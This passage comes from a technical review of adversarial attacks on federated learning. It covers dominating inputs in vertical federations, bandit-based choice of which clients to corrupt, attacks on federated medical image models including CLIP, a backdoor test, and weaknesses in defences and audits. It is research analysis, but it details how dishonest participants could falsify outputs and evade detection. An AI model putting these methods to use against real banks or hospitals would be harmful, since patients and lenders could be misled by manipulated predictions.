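Their defence combines adversarial training with a filter at the model's input. The filter uses singular value decomposition to split an image into patterns of different strengths, and the client learns which ones to weaken. On uneven CIFAR-10 data, this raised accuracy under attack by 4.6 to 9.3 percentage points over ordinary federated adversarial training. On uneven SVHN data, the gain was only 1.1 to 3.4 points, and accuracy under attack stayed below 37%. The attacker generated the attacks using its own local model, so these figures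 do not measure how well the defence works against an insider with the victim's exact parameters.

### Federation compared with training alone

Li and colleagues compared federation with pooling the data. Hospitals and banks often cannot pool data, so their more realistic alternative is to train alone, which only Kim and colleagues tested. The table gives accuracy under attack on Kim and colleagues' other data sets, including one of genuine and fake news articles. In the columns for training alone, an "insider" is another client that has trained only its own model.

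| Data and attacker | FedAvg | Alone | FedAvg, adversarial training | Alone, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, insider | 0% | 37% | 18% | 35% |
| CelebA, outsider | 13% | 34% | 69% | 37% |
| News, insider | 0% | 23% | 0% | 48% |
| News, outsider | 25% | 48% | 61% | 40% |
| CIFAR-100, insider | 1% | 4% | 7% | 7% |
| CIFAR-100, outsider | 2% | 2% | 31% | 9% |

Sharing a model exposes its users more to attacks by other participants. On every data set, the shared model resisted these attacks less well than models trained alone when neither had adversarial training. With adversarial training, it was still much less robust on CelebA and the news articles, and about as robust on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. An organisation that trains alone can also keep its parameters private, so no other member has a copy that it could use in an attack or leak.

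Whether a federation resists outside attackers better than clients that train alone depends on adversarial training. A federation that used it had much higher accuracy under attack than clients that trained alone, on all four data sets. Without it, training alone looked at least as safe. But that result may make training alone look safer than it is, because the outsider trained a substitute model with FedAvg, which resembles a federated target more than a small local model. Someone attacking a single hospital would probably build a substitute more like that hospital's model.

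Joining a federation can still be worthwhile if insider attacks are rare, because it usually improves accuracy on unaltered inputs. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained federation would give more correct answers than undefended models trained alone unless insiders had altered more than 93% of the inputs. On CelebA, the threshold is about 47%. On the news articles, clients that trained alone did better even without an attack. These calculations count every error equally, but attackers choose inputs where an error benefits them, so a small share of altered payments could cause most of a bank's losses.

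## Attacks when organisations hold different facts about the same people, 2022 onwards

In vertical federated learning, each participant trains only the part of the model that processes its own data. No participant has a full copy of the model on which to plan an attack in private, as every member of an ordinary federation does. An attacker therefore knows less about the model, but every prediction depends on what all the participants send, including any attacker among them.

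### How a vertical federation makes a decision

Suppose a bank knows how its customers repay their debts, and a retailer knows what the same people buy. They want to predict who will repay a loan without showing each other their records. After matching their shared customers, each trains a "bottom model" that turns its own fields into one or more numbers. A "top model" combines the two outputs into a decision:

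$$\hat{y} = g\left(f_B(x_B),\, f_R(x_R)\right)$$

Here $x_B$ is the bank's data about a customer and $x_R$ is the retailer's, $f_B$ and $f_R$ are the bottom models, and $g$ is the top model. The bank knows who defaulted, so it computes the loss during training. The retailer receives only the gradient for its own output and uses it to update its bottom model.

When someone applies for a loan, the bank sends the applicant's identifier to the retailer, which looks up that person's purchases and returns its output. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement for card fraud, in which a bank pays a payment company for each query.

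A hospital that has trained a model with FedAvg can classify a scan on its own computer, where the other members cannot interfere. The bank in this example, however, cannot score an application without the retailer, and cannot see whether the retailer used the applicant's real purchases. A dishonest retailer could train honestly for months and then falsify its contribution to the score for a single application.

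### An input that outweighs the others

Suppose the top model adds the two outputs and approves the loan if the total is above 0. The bank's output ranges from −2 for the worst payers to 2 for the best. The retailer's output is 0.1 times the applicant's orders in the past year, minus 1.2, so 17 orders give 0.5. If the retailer reports 52 orders, which is plausible at one a week, its output is 4 and the total is at least 2, so the model approves the loan whatever the bank's output.

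The logistic function converts the total into a predicted probability of repayment. When the retailer's output is 0, this probability ranges from 0.12 to 0.88, depending on the bank's data. When the retailer's output is 4, it ranges only from 0.88 to 0.998.

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *ADI*, called such an input an adversarial dominating input. Their paper first circulated in 2022 and was formally published in 2023. In terms of the example, a falsified share $x_R^*$ is dominating if the joint output $f$ hardly varies across the bank's customers:

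$$\text{Var}_{x_B}\left[f(x_R^*, x_B)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ sets how much variation to tolerate. For a logistic model, the paper proves that a dominating input always exists if the attacker's fields have any weight and can take arbitrarily extreme values. If those values are limited to a realistic range, a dominating input exists only under certain conditions. In the experiments, an input counted as dominating if it produced the attacker's chosen answer for at least 95% of the other party's test records, or 99% in a stricter version.

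An ordinary adversarial input is made for one applicant and usually fails when combined with another applicant's bank data, whereas a dishonest retailer could reuse a dominating input for anyone who paid a bribe.

A participant may also have a reason to attack without an accomplice, because some vertical federations pay participants according to how much their data influenced each prediction. On credit data, Pang and colleagues estimated that dominating inputs would raise the attacker's share of the payment from 46% to 86%. They could only estimate this because the software they tested did not calculate payments.

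### Finding dominating inputs

The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to its own data that minimises:

$$\alpha\, S(x_R+\delta, x_B) + \beta\, L(x_R+\delta, x_B, t) + \gamma \lVert \delta \rVert_2$$

$S$ measures how strongly the joint output responds to the bank's data, and $L$ is the loss for the attacker's chosen answer $t$. The last term penalises large changes, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the relative weights of the terms.

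The retailer cannot calculate $S$ directly because it has neither the bank's model nor its records. Pang and colleagues suggest recruiting a few customers of both companies who will reveal their bank records. Some also submit slightly changed records to the bank. The retailer compares the joint scores to estimate how much the bank's data matter. It then adjusts its own data for one accomplice after another, keeping the earlier changes, until the result works for nearly all of them. The team used 20 such records.

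The researchers tested six data sets, splitting the fields of each between two parties. The credit data set contained payment records from 30,000 bank customers, and the attacker held 13 of its 23 fields. For four of the data sets, the table gives the share of the attacker's records that dominated at least 95% of the other party's records. The last two columns show the results when the attacker could change each field only within a limit based on that field's normal variation.

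| Data set | Unaltered records | Random values | Black-box attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 25.0% | 52.7% | 54.1% | 87.6% |
| Photographs and their tags | 0% | 0% | 40.0% | 42.8% |
| MNIST digits, cut in half | 0.9% | 0% | 33.9% | 34.5% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, cut in half | 2.6% | 0% | 91.3% | 98.9% |

On the credit data, the black-box attack did hardly better than random values, and a quarter of the records dominated before anyone changed them. By the paper's count, 25,000 of the 30,000 customers were honest, so the model probably gave the favourable answer to most combinations of data anyway. A fraudster wants that answer and may get it without an optimiser, although Pang and colleagues argue that random values are less useful because the attacker cannot choose the answer. When the attacker could change its fields without limit, the black-box success rate rose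 to 99.0%.

Recruiting accomplices did not help on the credit data either. An attacker who knew only the range of the bank's fields succeeded on 54.0% of records. On MNIST, however, accomplices raised the success rate from 15.5% to 33.9%.

When one party held 19 of the 28 columns of each digit image, 72% of its unaltered records dominated the joint prediction, compared with under 1% when the columns were split evenly. The attack was harder with more participants. On MNIST, the white-box success rate fell from 34.5% with two parties to 9.4% with three and 3.2% with five. On CIFAR-10, it was still 49.3% with five.

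### Choosing which party to corrupt

Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning*, considered an outsider who intercepts messages between the clients and the server. The attacker alters the clients' outputs in transit rather than their records, but has the resources to corrupt only a few connections and does not know in advance which clients influence the decision most.

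For any chosen group of clients, the attacker makes small random changes to their outputs and estimates a gradient from how the server's score responds. The budget limits each change to a fraction $\beta$ of the outputs' range. If the outputs run from −1 to 3 and $\beta$ is 0.3, the attacker can change each number by up to 1.2.

Choosing which clients to corrupt is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. An attacker who can corrupt two of seven clients has 21 possible pairs, or "arms". Each attempt on a batch of records gives the attacker a success rate for one pair. The attacker must balance using the best pair so far against trying pairs that might be better.

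A standard solution, Thompson sampling, estimates each pair's success rate and how uncertain that estimate is. In each round, it draws a random plausible success rate for every pair and tries the pair with the highest draw. Yao and colleagues added a filter that ignores a pair if its best results fall below the leading pair's average. If the leading pair averages 70% success, a pair whose best batch reached 55% is ignored, while one that averages 50% but once reached 80% may stay in. Yao and colleagues proved that the expected number of attempts spent on each pair whose best results fall below the leader's average stays under a fixed limit, instead of growing with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

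On six data sets, the attack made the server give a chosen answer for 38% to 99% of the records. One set had 23 fields about credit-card customers in Taiwan, divided among six or seven clients (the paper gives both numbers). In one test on clothing images, the method settled on the best of the 21 pairs after about 140 rounds, while plain Thompson sampling was still trying others.

This attacker needs to send many queries. Yao and colleagues allowed 2,000 per record because servers accept repeated queries in case messages get lost. On the credit data, the attack tried 32 records in each of 50 rounds before it began filtering, which could take up to 3.2 million queries. The real number would be lower because the attack stops once it succeeds on a record, but a bank should still notice. A strict limit on repeated queries would help, since the success rate generally rose with the number allowed.

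Encrypting and authenticating the messages would also keep out an attacker who controls only the network, but not one who has broken into a client's computers and can alter the output before encryption.

### Limiting each party's output

If one party's output can outweigh the others, the server could cap it. The table uses the earlier example of the bank and the retailer, with four applicants and a cap that keeps every output between −1 and 1. The model approves a loan only if the outputs add up to more than 0.

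| Applicant | Bank's output | Retailer's honest output | Total | Total if retailer sends 4 | Capped total | Capped total if retailer sends 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.8 | −1.2 | 0.6 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| C | −0.4 | −0.6 | −1.0 | 3.6 | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| D | −2.0 | 0.7 | −1.3 | 2.0 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

Without the cap, the retailer can get loans for both C and D. With the cap, the bank's strong evidence against D is enough for the model to refuse D, but the retailer can still get a loan for C, a borderline case. The cap also makes the model refuse B even when everyone is honest, because it hides how good B's repayment record is. If B would have repaid, the bank loses a good customer.

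Capping only the retailer's output would avoid refusing B. A cap of 0.3 on the retailer would also protect C, but then the retailer's data could rarely change a decision, and the bank would have little reason to pay for it. Training the model with the cap in place might recover some of the lost accuracy.

Neither Pang and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues tested such a cap. The closest equivalent is Yao and colleagues' budget, which they describe as the limit that a simple anomaly detector would enforce. On the clothing images, raising $\beta$ above 0.3 had almost no effect on the success rate, so a limit above 0.3 would offer little protection.

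### Detection, retraining and audits

Adversarial training did not reliably stop dominating inputs. Pang and colleagues found that on credit data it raised the white-box attack's success rate from 87.6% to 96.0% at the 95% threshold but lowered it from 52.6% to 40.8% at the 99% threshold. The training used ordinary adversarial inputs, which are not designed to cancel out the other party's influence.

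A detector that grouped similar bottom-model outputs correctly classified 72% of credit inputs in an evenly mixed set, where guessing would get 50%. It needed labelled examples of the attack and access to the suspect's outputs. Retraining on known dominating inputs neutralised 64% of them on MNIST and 94% on CIFAR-10 with little change in accuracy. But it gave the honest party more influence, which that party could later abuse.

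Yao and colleagues tried three defences on the clothing images. When the attacker had a small budget and would accept any wrong answer, randomised smoothing and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the top model, barely reduced the attack's success rate. An autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct normal outputs, reduced it by 35% to 72%.

The server could also stop returning scores to the other parties. This would make gradients harder to estimate and help privacy, since *PRIVEE* (2025) warns that shared scores can reveal other parties' data. But Huang and colleagues' attacker did not rely on returned scores. It trained a substitute for the top model and prepared one set of alterations to use on every customer. This lowered accuracy by an average of 34.49%, and existing detectors caught only 29% of the altered results.

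Their defence is an audit in which trusted hardware at the data supplier, working with the coordinator, recomputes a secret random sample of the supplier's outputs. If the supplier has falsified more than 5.4% of them, the audit detects it with 99.99% probability. If the checks are independent, about 166 are enough at that rate, because the chance of missing every falsified output is $0.946^{166}$, or about 0.01%. But the same number of checks would catch a supplier that falsified one output in 1,000 only 15% of the time. A retailer that helps a few accomplices might therefore escape detection for a long time.

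The audit uses hashes to compare the data with a stored version, so it would probably also miss purchases that the retailer invented before storing them. *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* (2025) instead suggests differential privacy against attacks made while the model is in use. Differential privacy limits what outputs reveal, but would not by itself stop a participant from sending false outputs.

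### Hospitals, laboratories and insurers

The same arrangement can arise in medicine. A hospital might hold patients' scans while an outside laboratory holds their blood results, and a joint model might use both to predict who needs urgent treatment. An insurer could also contribute past claims. A laboratory paid according to its influence on the model would have a reason to exaggerate that influence, and an insurer might want the model to recommend cheaper care.

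A doctor may find such an attack harder to notice than an altered scan, because the hospital receives only the laboratory's intermediate output, not the blood results themselves. If the doctor has ordered the same tests separately, the hospital could compare those results with the prediction, but it would then have less need for the federation.

Pang and Yao and their colleagues did not use patient records. The closest test to a medical one used a model that answers questions about everyday photographs, where one party holds the pictures and the other asks the questions. Pang and colleagues note that similar models are used on medical images. In the black-box test with limited changes, 10.9% of the pictures could be altered so that they determined the answer to every question asked about them. An imaging centre that altered an image this way could give a hospital the same false answer however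 the doctor phrased the question.

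## Tests on federated medical models, 2023 onwards

In 2023, researchers began to attack medical image models that several clients had trained together. They have published few such tests, all with simulated hospitals as the clients. The results conflict on whether giving each hospital its own model helps.

### Three clients with slightly different copies

In *Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging*, Darzi, Dubost and colleagues (2023) tested attacks by an insider who trains honestly and alters scans after training.

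The team simulated three clients, each with different parts of public data sets. FedAvg combined their models over 50 rounds, and each client made 20 passes over its data per round. The clients trained a small convolutional network to detect two types of brain tumour, meningioma and glioma, in MRI scans of 100 × 100 pixels, and cancer in lymph-node images of 96 × 96 pixels. Each task had between 1,400 and 2,200 images. The clients took turns as the attacker, with 100 test images each.

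As a form of differential privacy, the clients added random noise to their parameters before sending them, and the server added more to the copies it sent back. The noise made each client's copy slightly different, so an adversarial input crafted on one copy had to transfer to the others.

Darzi and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it changed the predicted label, even if the original prediction was wrong, and averaged the success rate over all clients. With 40 steps of PGD, the rate was 33% for meningioma, 64% for glioma and 82% for lymph nodes.

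An insider can improve its success rate by testing each alteration on its own copy of the model and discarding those that fail. The PGD alterations that passed this test also fooled the other clients 75% to 84% of the time. Darzi and colleagues concluded that the noise was not very reliable as a defence. They advised hospitals to prefer small federations of trusted partners and not to impose uniform preprocessing, because similar data help attacks to transfer. They acknowledged that more varied data could make the shared model less accurate.

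### Reusing gradients from earlier rounds

A member of a federation receives many versions of the model during training. Darzi, Dubost and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Medical Federated Learning*, used these versions to prepare an attack in advance. In each of the last ten rounds, the attacker takes the images it plans to alter and computes

$$\nabla_x L\left(g(x+\delta;\, w_t),\; g(x;\, w_t)\right)$$

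Here $g$ is the model with parameters $w_t$ at round $t$, $x$ is the original image and $\delta$ is the noise saved so far. $L$ measures how far the noise has moved the model's output. The attacker subtracts each colour channel's average from the gradient, limits the result to the perturbation budget and saves it as the new $\delta$. After training, the attacker adds the saved noise to the image and takes one ordinary attack step.

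| Images | Clean accuracy | Success, 20 PGD steps | Success, 40 PGD steps | Success, saved noise and one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meningioma | 84.12% | 27.52% | 32.99% | 63.92% |
| Glioma | 61.84% | 51.83% | 63.77% | 70.55% |
| Lymph nodes | 77.01% | 60.98% | 82.27% | 90.92% |

The single step took 0.2 to 0.4 seconds per batch, compared with 7 to 11 seconds for 40 steps. But these times exclude preparing the noise, which requires at least ten earlier gradient calculations for each image.

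The comparison also put ordinary PGD at a disadvantage. The budget was 0.05 and each step changed a pixel by 0.001, so 40 steps could move it by only 0.04 from its starting point, and 20 steps by only 0.02. The saved noise could already be close to the limit before the final step. In a separate test in the same paper, a step size of 0.005 worked best, five times the one used here. PGD with larger steps might have closed much of the gap.

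Some of the attacks counted as successes would have helped the patient by correcting the model's mistakes. On lymph node images, the model's clean accuracy was 77%, and the attack changed 91% of its labels. If both figures describe the same images, the attack changed a wrong label on at least 14 in every 100. There were only two possible labels, so each of these changes made the label correct.

Darzi and colleagues reported that saved noise improves transfer, but their results were mixed. Among lymph-node images that fooled the attacker's own copy, the share that also fooled other clients rose from 80% to 87% with PGD but fell from 91% to 86% with FGSM. For meningioma, the differences were below two percentage points and could easily be due to chance with so few images.

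The method also requires the attacker to have the scan before training ends, so a hospital could not use it to prepare noise for a patient who arrives later. The hospital could still run PGD on its copy of the finished model, and the few extra seconds would matter little if it wanted to alter only one scan.

### Retraining and noise in Fed-Safe

*Fed-Safe* (Darzi, Sijtsema and van Ooijen, 2023) uses differences between the clients' copies of the model as a defence. The clients first train a shared model with differential privacy. The server then makes adversarial inputs with that model, retrains it on altered and unaltered images, and adds different random noise to each client's copy.

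Retraining makes the model harder to fool, and the noise is meant to make attacks transfer less well. Clients also do not have to run adversarial training themselves. However, the server needs suitable medical images, which many federations cannot provide.

The team compared Fed-Safe with adversarial training on the same three tasks. The table shows the success rate on the attacker's own copy and then the average over clients, for the smallest and largest attacks:

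| Images | Attack size | Adversarial training | Fed-Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningioma | 0.005 | 12%, 5% | 10%, 2% |
| Meningioma | 0.05 | 46%, 27% | 41%, 15% |
| Glioma | 0.005 | 3%, 0% | 3%, 0% |
| Glioma | 0.05 | 3%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Lymph nodes | 0.005 | 32%, 8% | 31%, 8% |
| Lymph nodes | 0.05 | 54%, 32% | 65%, 34% |

Fed-Safe did better than adversarial training on meningioma, but slightly worse on lymph nodes under the largest attack. The paper claims reductions of up to 27% in the average success rate, but the largest difference in its table is 12 percentage points.

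In another test on meningioma, the attack succeeded on about 0.3% of images with differential privacy, whether the perturbation budget was 0.01 or 0.07. Gradient masking could explain these near-perfect results, since a bigger budget should help the attacker, and Athalye and colleagues listed its failure to do so as a symptom. A model that gave nearly every image the same answer would also produce this result, because its labels would rarely change. Accuracy on unaltered images would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper's tables do not include it for the defended models.

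Members could also weaken the defence by averaging their copies. If the server adds independent noise to each copy, averaging two reduces the noise by about 30%, and averaging four halves it. Darzi and colleagues did not test this attack.

### Altered scans in the training data

*Data Poisoning Attack Defense and Evolutionary Domain Adaptation* (Kim and Yoo, IJCAI 2025) presents a defence for models that outline the heart's chambers and muscle in MRI scans. The attacker makes adversarial inputs with FGSM, PGD or a third method, but adds them to the training data of two of the eight clients. This is poisoning, although the paper also describes its results as adversarial robustness.

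The Dice score measures how closely the model's outline matches the correct one. If the model marks 100 pixels, the correct region has 120 and they share 90, the score is 2 × 90 / (100 + 120), or 82%. On scans from several makes of scanner, poisoning with PGD lowered FedAvg's Dice score from 86.4% to 68.8%. With the AdaShield-FL defence, the score was 82.9% under attack and 88.4% without an attack.

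The server flags suspicious clients by how quickly and smoothly their training loss falls. A flagged client then rebuilds its scans before training on them again. The network separates the features it uses to rebuild a scan from those it uses to outline the heart. Attacks disturbed the outlining features much more, so the client rebuilds each scan from the other features.

A hospital might be able to clean incoming scans the same way, but Kim and Yoo did not test this. Like other checks made during training, the detector would miss an insider who trains honestly.

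### A federated model that links images and text

*Secure yet fragile* (Fime, Samiha and colleagues, April 2026) reports the most extensive test of evasion in this group. The test started from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. CLIP turns an image and a text into lists of numbers called embeddings, which are close together when the text fits the image. It can classify an image by comparing it with a description of each class. Without further training, it classified only 4% of the organ images correctly.

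Five simulated clients trained the model for 50 rounds on three sets from MedMNIST, a public collection of small medical images. One set covers 11 organs in CT slices, another nine types of colon tissue, and the third eight types of kidney cell. Most of each client's images came from a single class.

In the main experiments, the clients left CLIP's image encoder unchanged and trained only the final classification layer (the head). Fime and colleagues compared FedAvg with FedProx, a variant that limits how far clients drift, and with two personalised methods, FedBN and FedPer. Each client keeps its own batch-normalisation layers in FedBN and its own head in FedPer.

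With the encoder frozen, FedPer clients share nothing they have learned, and each trains its head alone on top of the same public encoder. This may explain why FedPer reached only 41% clean accuracy on organs, compared with 90% for FedAvg.

The attacker had full access to one client's model. It used FGSM, PGD and two related methods. The basic iterative method (BIM) is PGD without the random start, and MI-FGSM carries over part of each step's direction to the next. The table gives clean accuracy, followed by accuracy under the weakest PGD attack:

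| Training method | Organs | Colon tissue | Kidney cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 90.12% → 77.01% | 84.74% → 37.84% | 58.96% → 3.73% |
| FedProx | 76.08% → 5.63% | 75.45% → 4.97% | 45.99% → 0.11% |
| FedBN | 72.93% → 2.77% | 72.88% → 1.45% | 41.70% → 0.03% |
| FedPer | 40.84% → 0.84% | 75.75% → 0.13% | 45.96% → 0.01% |

Fime and colleagues suggest that personalisation and local normalisation make a model more sensitive to attack, but FedProx also collapsed under attack, even though it gives every client the same model. All four methods used the same frozen encoder, so the difference in robustness must come from the small head that the clients trained. The paper does not isolate what made FedAvg's head harder to attack.

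It also describes local perturbations as spreading through the federation when the server combines updates. The attacks in the table could not have done this, because they altered test images after training.

### How strong the attacks were

The weak, medium and strong attacks had budgets of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05. The iterative attacks took ten steps of 0.0006, 0.001 or 0.003, so the steps could move a pixel by at most 0.006, 0.01 or 0.03 in total, which is less than the budget at each strength.

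This explains why, in the weak setting, FedAvg's accuracy on the organ data was 66.34% after one FGSM step but 77.01% after ten PGD steps, even though an iterative attack should do more damage. When iterative and single-step attacks could both move a pixel by exactly 0.01, the iterative attack did do more damage, with accuracy at 62.82% under medium BIM and 66.34% under weak FGSM. The 77.01% figure therefore overstates FedAvg's robustness, and an insider could choose larger steps.

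In another respect, the attack had too much freedom. The organ and kidney images are greyscale, and the team copied each into three colour channels to suit CLIP. The size of the reported changes matches an attack on all three channels of a 224 × 224 image. An attacker who had to save the result as a greyscale scan could not change a pixel's three copies separately.

Fime and colleagues also used SSIM, an index that compares the structure of two images, to measure how visible the changes were. They treated changes as invisible if the score was at least 0.85, but no clinician examined the images. The weak attack met this threshold on all three sets, the medium one missed it on kidney cells, and the strong one missed it on all three.

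### Training the whole model

When the clients trained the encoder as well, the ranking reversed. The team repeated the test on organs only:

| Training method | Weak PGD, head trained | Weak PGD, whole model trained | Strong PGD, whole model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 77.01% | 5.21% | 2.36% |
| FedProx | 5.63% | 89.36% | 74.77% |
| FedBN | 2.77% | 96.41% | 89.33% |
| FedPer | 0.84% | 91.70% | 82.07% |

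These results rank FedAvg as the most fragile method and FedBN as the most robust, but FedAvg's training had probably failed before the attack. Its attack success rate was only 8.79%. In the paper's other results, this rate behaves like the share of images whose label changed. If that holds here, the model's accuracy before the attack was at most 5.21% + 8.79% = 14%, which is close to guessing with 11 classes.

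FedBN's result is harder to explain, because it had no adversarial training and the undefended medical models in earlier white-box tests usually fell to about 0% accuracy. The short steps explain only part of it, since FGSM used the full budget of 0.05 and still left 88.91% accuracy. The gradients may have been uninformative, or training the encoder may have made the model more robust. Testing with more and larger steps, or with an attack transferred from another model, could distinguish between these explanations.

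Fime and colleagues credit local normalisation, but FedPer and FedProx also did well without it, so the results don't establish that FedBN is safer. The results show that the ranking depends on which parts of the model the clients train, and a hospital cannot choose a method from either column alone.

### Two defences at the time of use

Fime and colleagues then tried two defences that need no retraining. Xing, Zhao and Sebe had designed the first, test-time counterattack (TTC), for CLIP models that classify images without task-specific training. As Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, observed, attacked images have unusually stable embeddings. A little random noise moves them less than it moves the embeddings of ordinary images. TTC measures this movement as

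$$\tau = \frac{\lVert f(x+n) - f(x) \rVert}{\lVert f(x) \rVert}$$

where $f(x)$ is the image's embedding and $n$ is the noise. If an embedding has length 10 and moves by 1, $\tau$ is 0.1. Xing and colleagues set the threshold at 0.2, so TTC would treat this image as suspicious. It would then take two PGD steps that push the embedding as far as possible from where it started, in the hope of undoing the attack. If the embedding had moved by 3, TTC would leave the image alone apart from the noise.

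The second defence, CLIPure, changes the embedding instead of the image. It uses a generative model to estimate how likely an embedding is among those of clean images, then adjusts the embedding step by step to make it more likely.

According to the paper, TTC consistently lowers the attack success rate and recovers some accuracy, and CLIPure works better still. The accuracies for FedAvg under PGD give a less favourable picture:

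| Images and attack | No defence | TTC | CLIPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organs, weak | 77.01% | 20.97% | 73.75% |
| Organs, strong | 49.07% | 16.19% | 53.18% |
| Colon tissue, weak | 37.84% | 31.34% | 39.03% |
| Colon tissue, strong | 12.42% | 22.74% | 19.23% |
| Kidney cells, weak | 3.73% | 32.07% | 3.72% |
| Kidney cells, strong | 0.00% | 32.07% | 0.00% |

On organs, TTC reduced accuracy far more than the attack did. It lowered FedAvg's accuracy in all 12 combinations of attack and strength, although the paper says organs showed the greatest recovery. The threshold may be the reason. Xing and colleagues chose it using clean images from mostly non-medical data sets, and CT slices may have stable embeddings even when unaltered. TTC would then push the embeddings of both healthy and diseased scans away from the right answer. Accuracy on unaltered images would show whether this happened, but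 the paper does not report it for either defence.

Accuracy on kidney cells recovered to 32.07% for every attack at every strength. A model that gave every image the same answer would score this if 32.07% of the test images belonged to that class. The paper's other figures do not fit this explanation neatly. Results differed slightly between repeated runs and the attack success rate was above 60%, but a constant answer would make both zero. Even so, recovering to exactly the same accuracy 12 times is little evidence that the defence works.

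CLIPure did little harm to FedAvg. It raised accuracy by about four percentage points against strong PGD on organs and seven on colon tissue, lowered it by about three against weak PGD on organs, and made no difference on kidney cells. With FedPer on organs, the defended model's accuracy was 28% under weak PGD and 39% under strong PGD. Accuracy should not be higher under a stronger attack, and the paper does not explain this result.

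Classification took 1.2 times as long with TTC and 1.8 times as long with CLIPure, which a radiology department could probably accept. The more serious problem is that the attacker in these tests did not take either defence into account. Xing and colleagues note that attacks designed for a particular defence have beaten earlier defences of this kind. An insider could run TTC or CLIPure locally and keep adjusting a scan until it fooled the defended model.

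### A backdoor test

Fime and colleagues also let a client plant a backdoor. With FedAvg, the trigger worked on 99.93% of colon images and 100% of kidney images. But accuracy on clean colon images was only 18.69%, so ordinary testing would have exposed the damage. Accuracy on clean kidney images was again 32.07%. If the model gave the same answer for every image and the attacker had chosen that answer, the trigger would appear to work every time without having any effect.

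### When personalisation helps

Before these tests, Kim and colleagues had found that personalised models resist attacks by insiders better than a shared model does, most clearly with pFedDef. Fime and colleagues attacked each model using its own gradients, whereas Kim and colleagues altered inputs using one client's model and tested them on another's. This difference may explain why FedPer's 0.84% seems to contradict the earlier finding.

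Both results can be right under the approximation that Andreina and colleagues used, which multiplies the size of the change by the length of the victim's gradient and the cosine between the two models' gradients. Suppose the change is 0.1, a shared model's gradient has length 5, and a personalised model's has length 10. The cosine between two clients' personalised models is 0.3:

| Victim's model | Rise in loss, attack made on the victim's model | Rise in loss, attack made on another client's model |
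|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Personalised | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The personalised model is twice as sensitive to an attack made with its own gradients, but safer against an attack from another hospital. Personalisation could therefore help against a dishonest partner, but not against an intruder who copies the model from the victim's own computer. The Fed-Safe results fit this pattern, since attacks usually worked much better on the attacker's own noisy copy than on average.

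The benefit depends on which part of the model is personal. In Fime and colleagues' main experiments, every client used the same public encoder. Xing and colleagues describe an existing attack on CLIP that pushes an image's embedding away from its original position without using labels or a classification head. An attacker could therefore use the public encoder to prepare an altered image without joining the federation. Nobody has tested whether a private head would stop such an attack. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, each client used its own mixture of whole networks, which gives an attacker less to copy.

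A direct test would train one set of personalised medical models and attack each model twice, once using its own gradients and once using gradients from another client's model. Fime and colleagues ran only the attacks that used each model's own gradients.

### How closely the tests resemble hospitals

The evidence on evasion comes from federations of three or five simulated clients, each with part of a public data set. Those sizes are realistic for a hospital consortium, but the data are less so, because the researchers created the differences between clients by dividing existing collections.

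The images are also small. Shrinking a scan to 100 × 100 pixels can remove fine detail that a radiologist relies on, and it leaves an attacker fewer pixels to alter. Full-size scans might therefore be easier to attack, by the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, although a real network may not behave that way.

In *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic dataset of scans from 102 patients at five centres with different scanners. Four centres trained a model that turns a brain MRI into a synthetic CT scan, which doctors can use to plan radiotherapy, and the fifth provided data for an external test.

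The study, published in July 2026, covered privacy and poisoning but not evasion. Without secure aggregation to hide the individual updates, someone with access to the server could tell very reliably whether a patient's scans had been used in training. When the team replaced the largest training centre's scans with noise, the average error at the other four centres rose from between 87 and 119 Hounsfield units (the scale of density in CT scans) to between 740 and 790. Taking the median of the clients' parameters instead of the average kept the error between 85 and 131. The federation was too small to use Krum.

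An evasion test on this system would need a different measure of success, since the output is an image rather than a label. Raggio and colleagues warn that poisoning could introduce small, systematic errors into a synthetic CT, which could pass routine checks and carry over into the calculated radiation dose. An altered MRI might cause the same kind of error for a single patient.

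## Use in hospitals and banks, and the duties that apply, to December 2026

Hospitals on several continents have trained models together on real patients' data, and banks have run trials with artificial payments. Most of these projects are research or trials rather than routine services. Anyone who receives the trained model could use its parameters to plan an attack, so how each project distributes its model matters as much as the project's size.

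### Hospital federations

The EXAM model predicts how much oxygen a patient with COVID-19 symptoms will need 24 and 72 hours after reaching an emergency department. *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth and Zhong, 2021) describes how 20 institutions trained the model on 16,148 cases, using chest X-rays, vital signs and laboratory results. Models trained at a single site had an average AUC of 0.795 for the 24-hour prediction on the sites' own test patients, while the shared model averaged 0.920.

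When training ended, every site received the best global model and the other sites' best local models, so a dishonest member could have studied another hospital's own model as well as the shared one. By the end of October 2020, outsiders also had white-box access to the global model, because it was public on a download site run by NVIDIA, the chip company that coordinated the study. EXAM had no regulatory approval, and its developers restricted it to research.

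*Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that outlines glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, on MRI scans. The project, FeTS, used data on 6,314 patients from 71 sites. Sixteen sites had contributed to an existing public data set, 49 trained the model on their own scans, and six only tested it. The shared model outlined the tumour core, the part that surgeons target, 33% better than a model trained on the public data alone.

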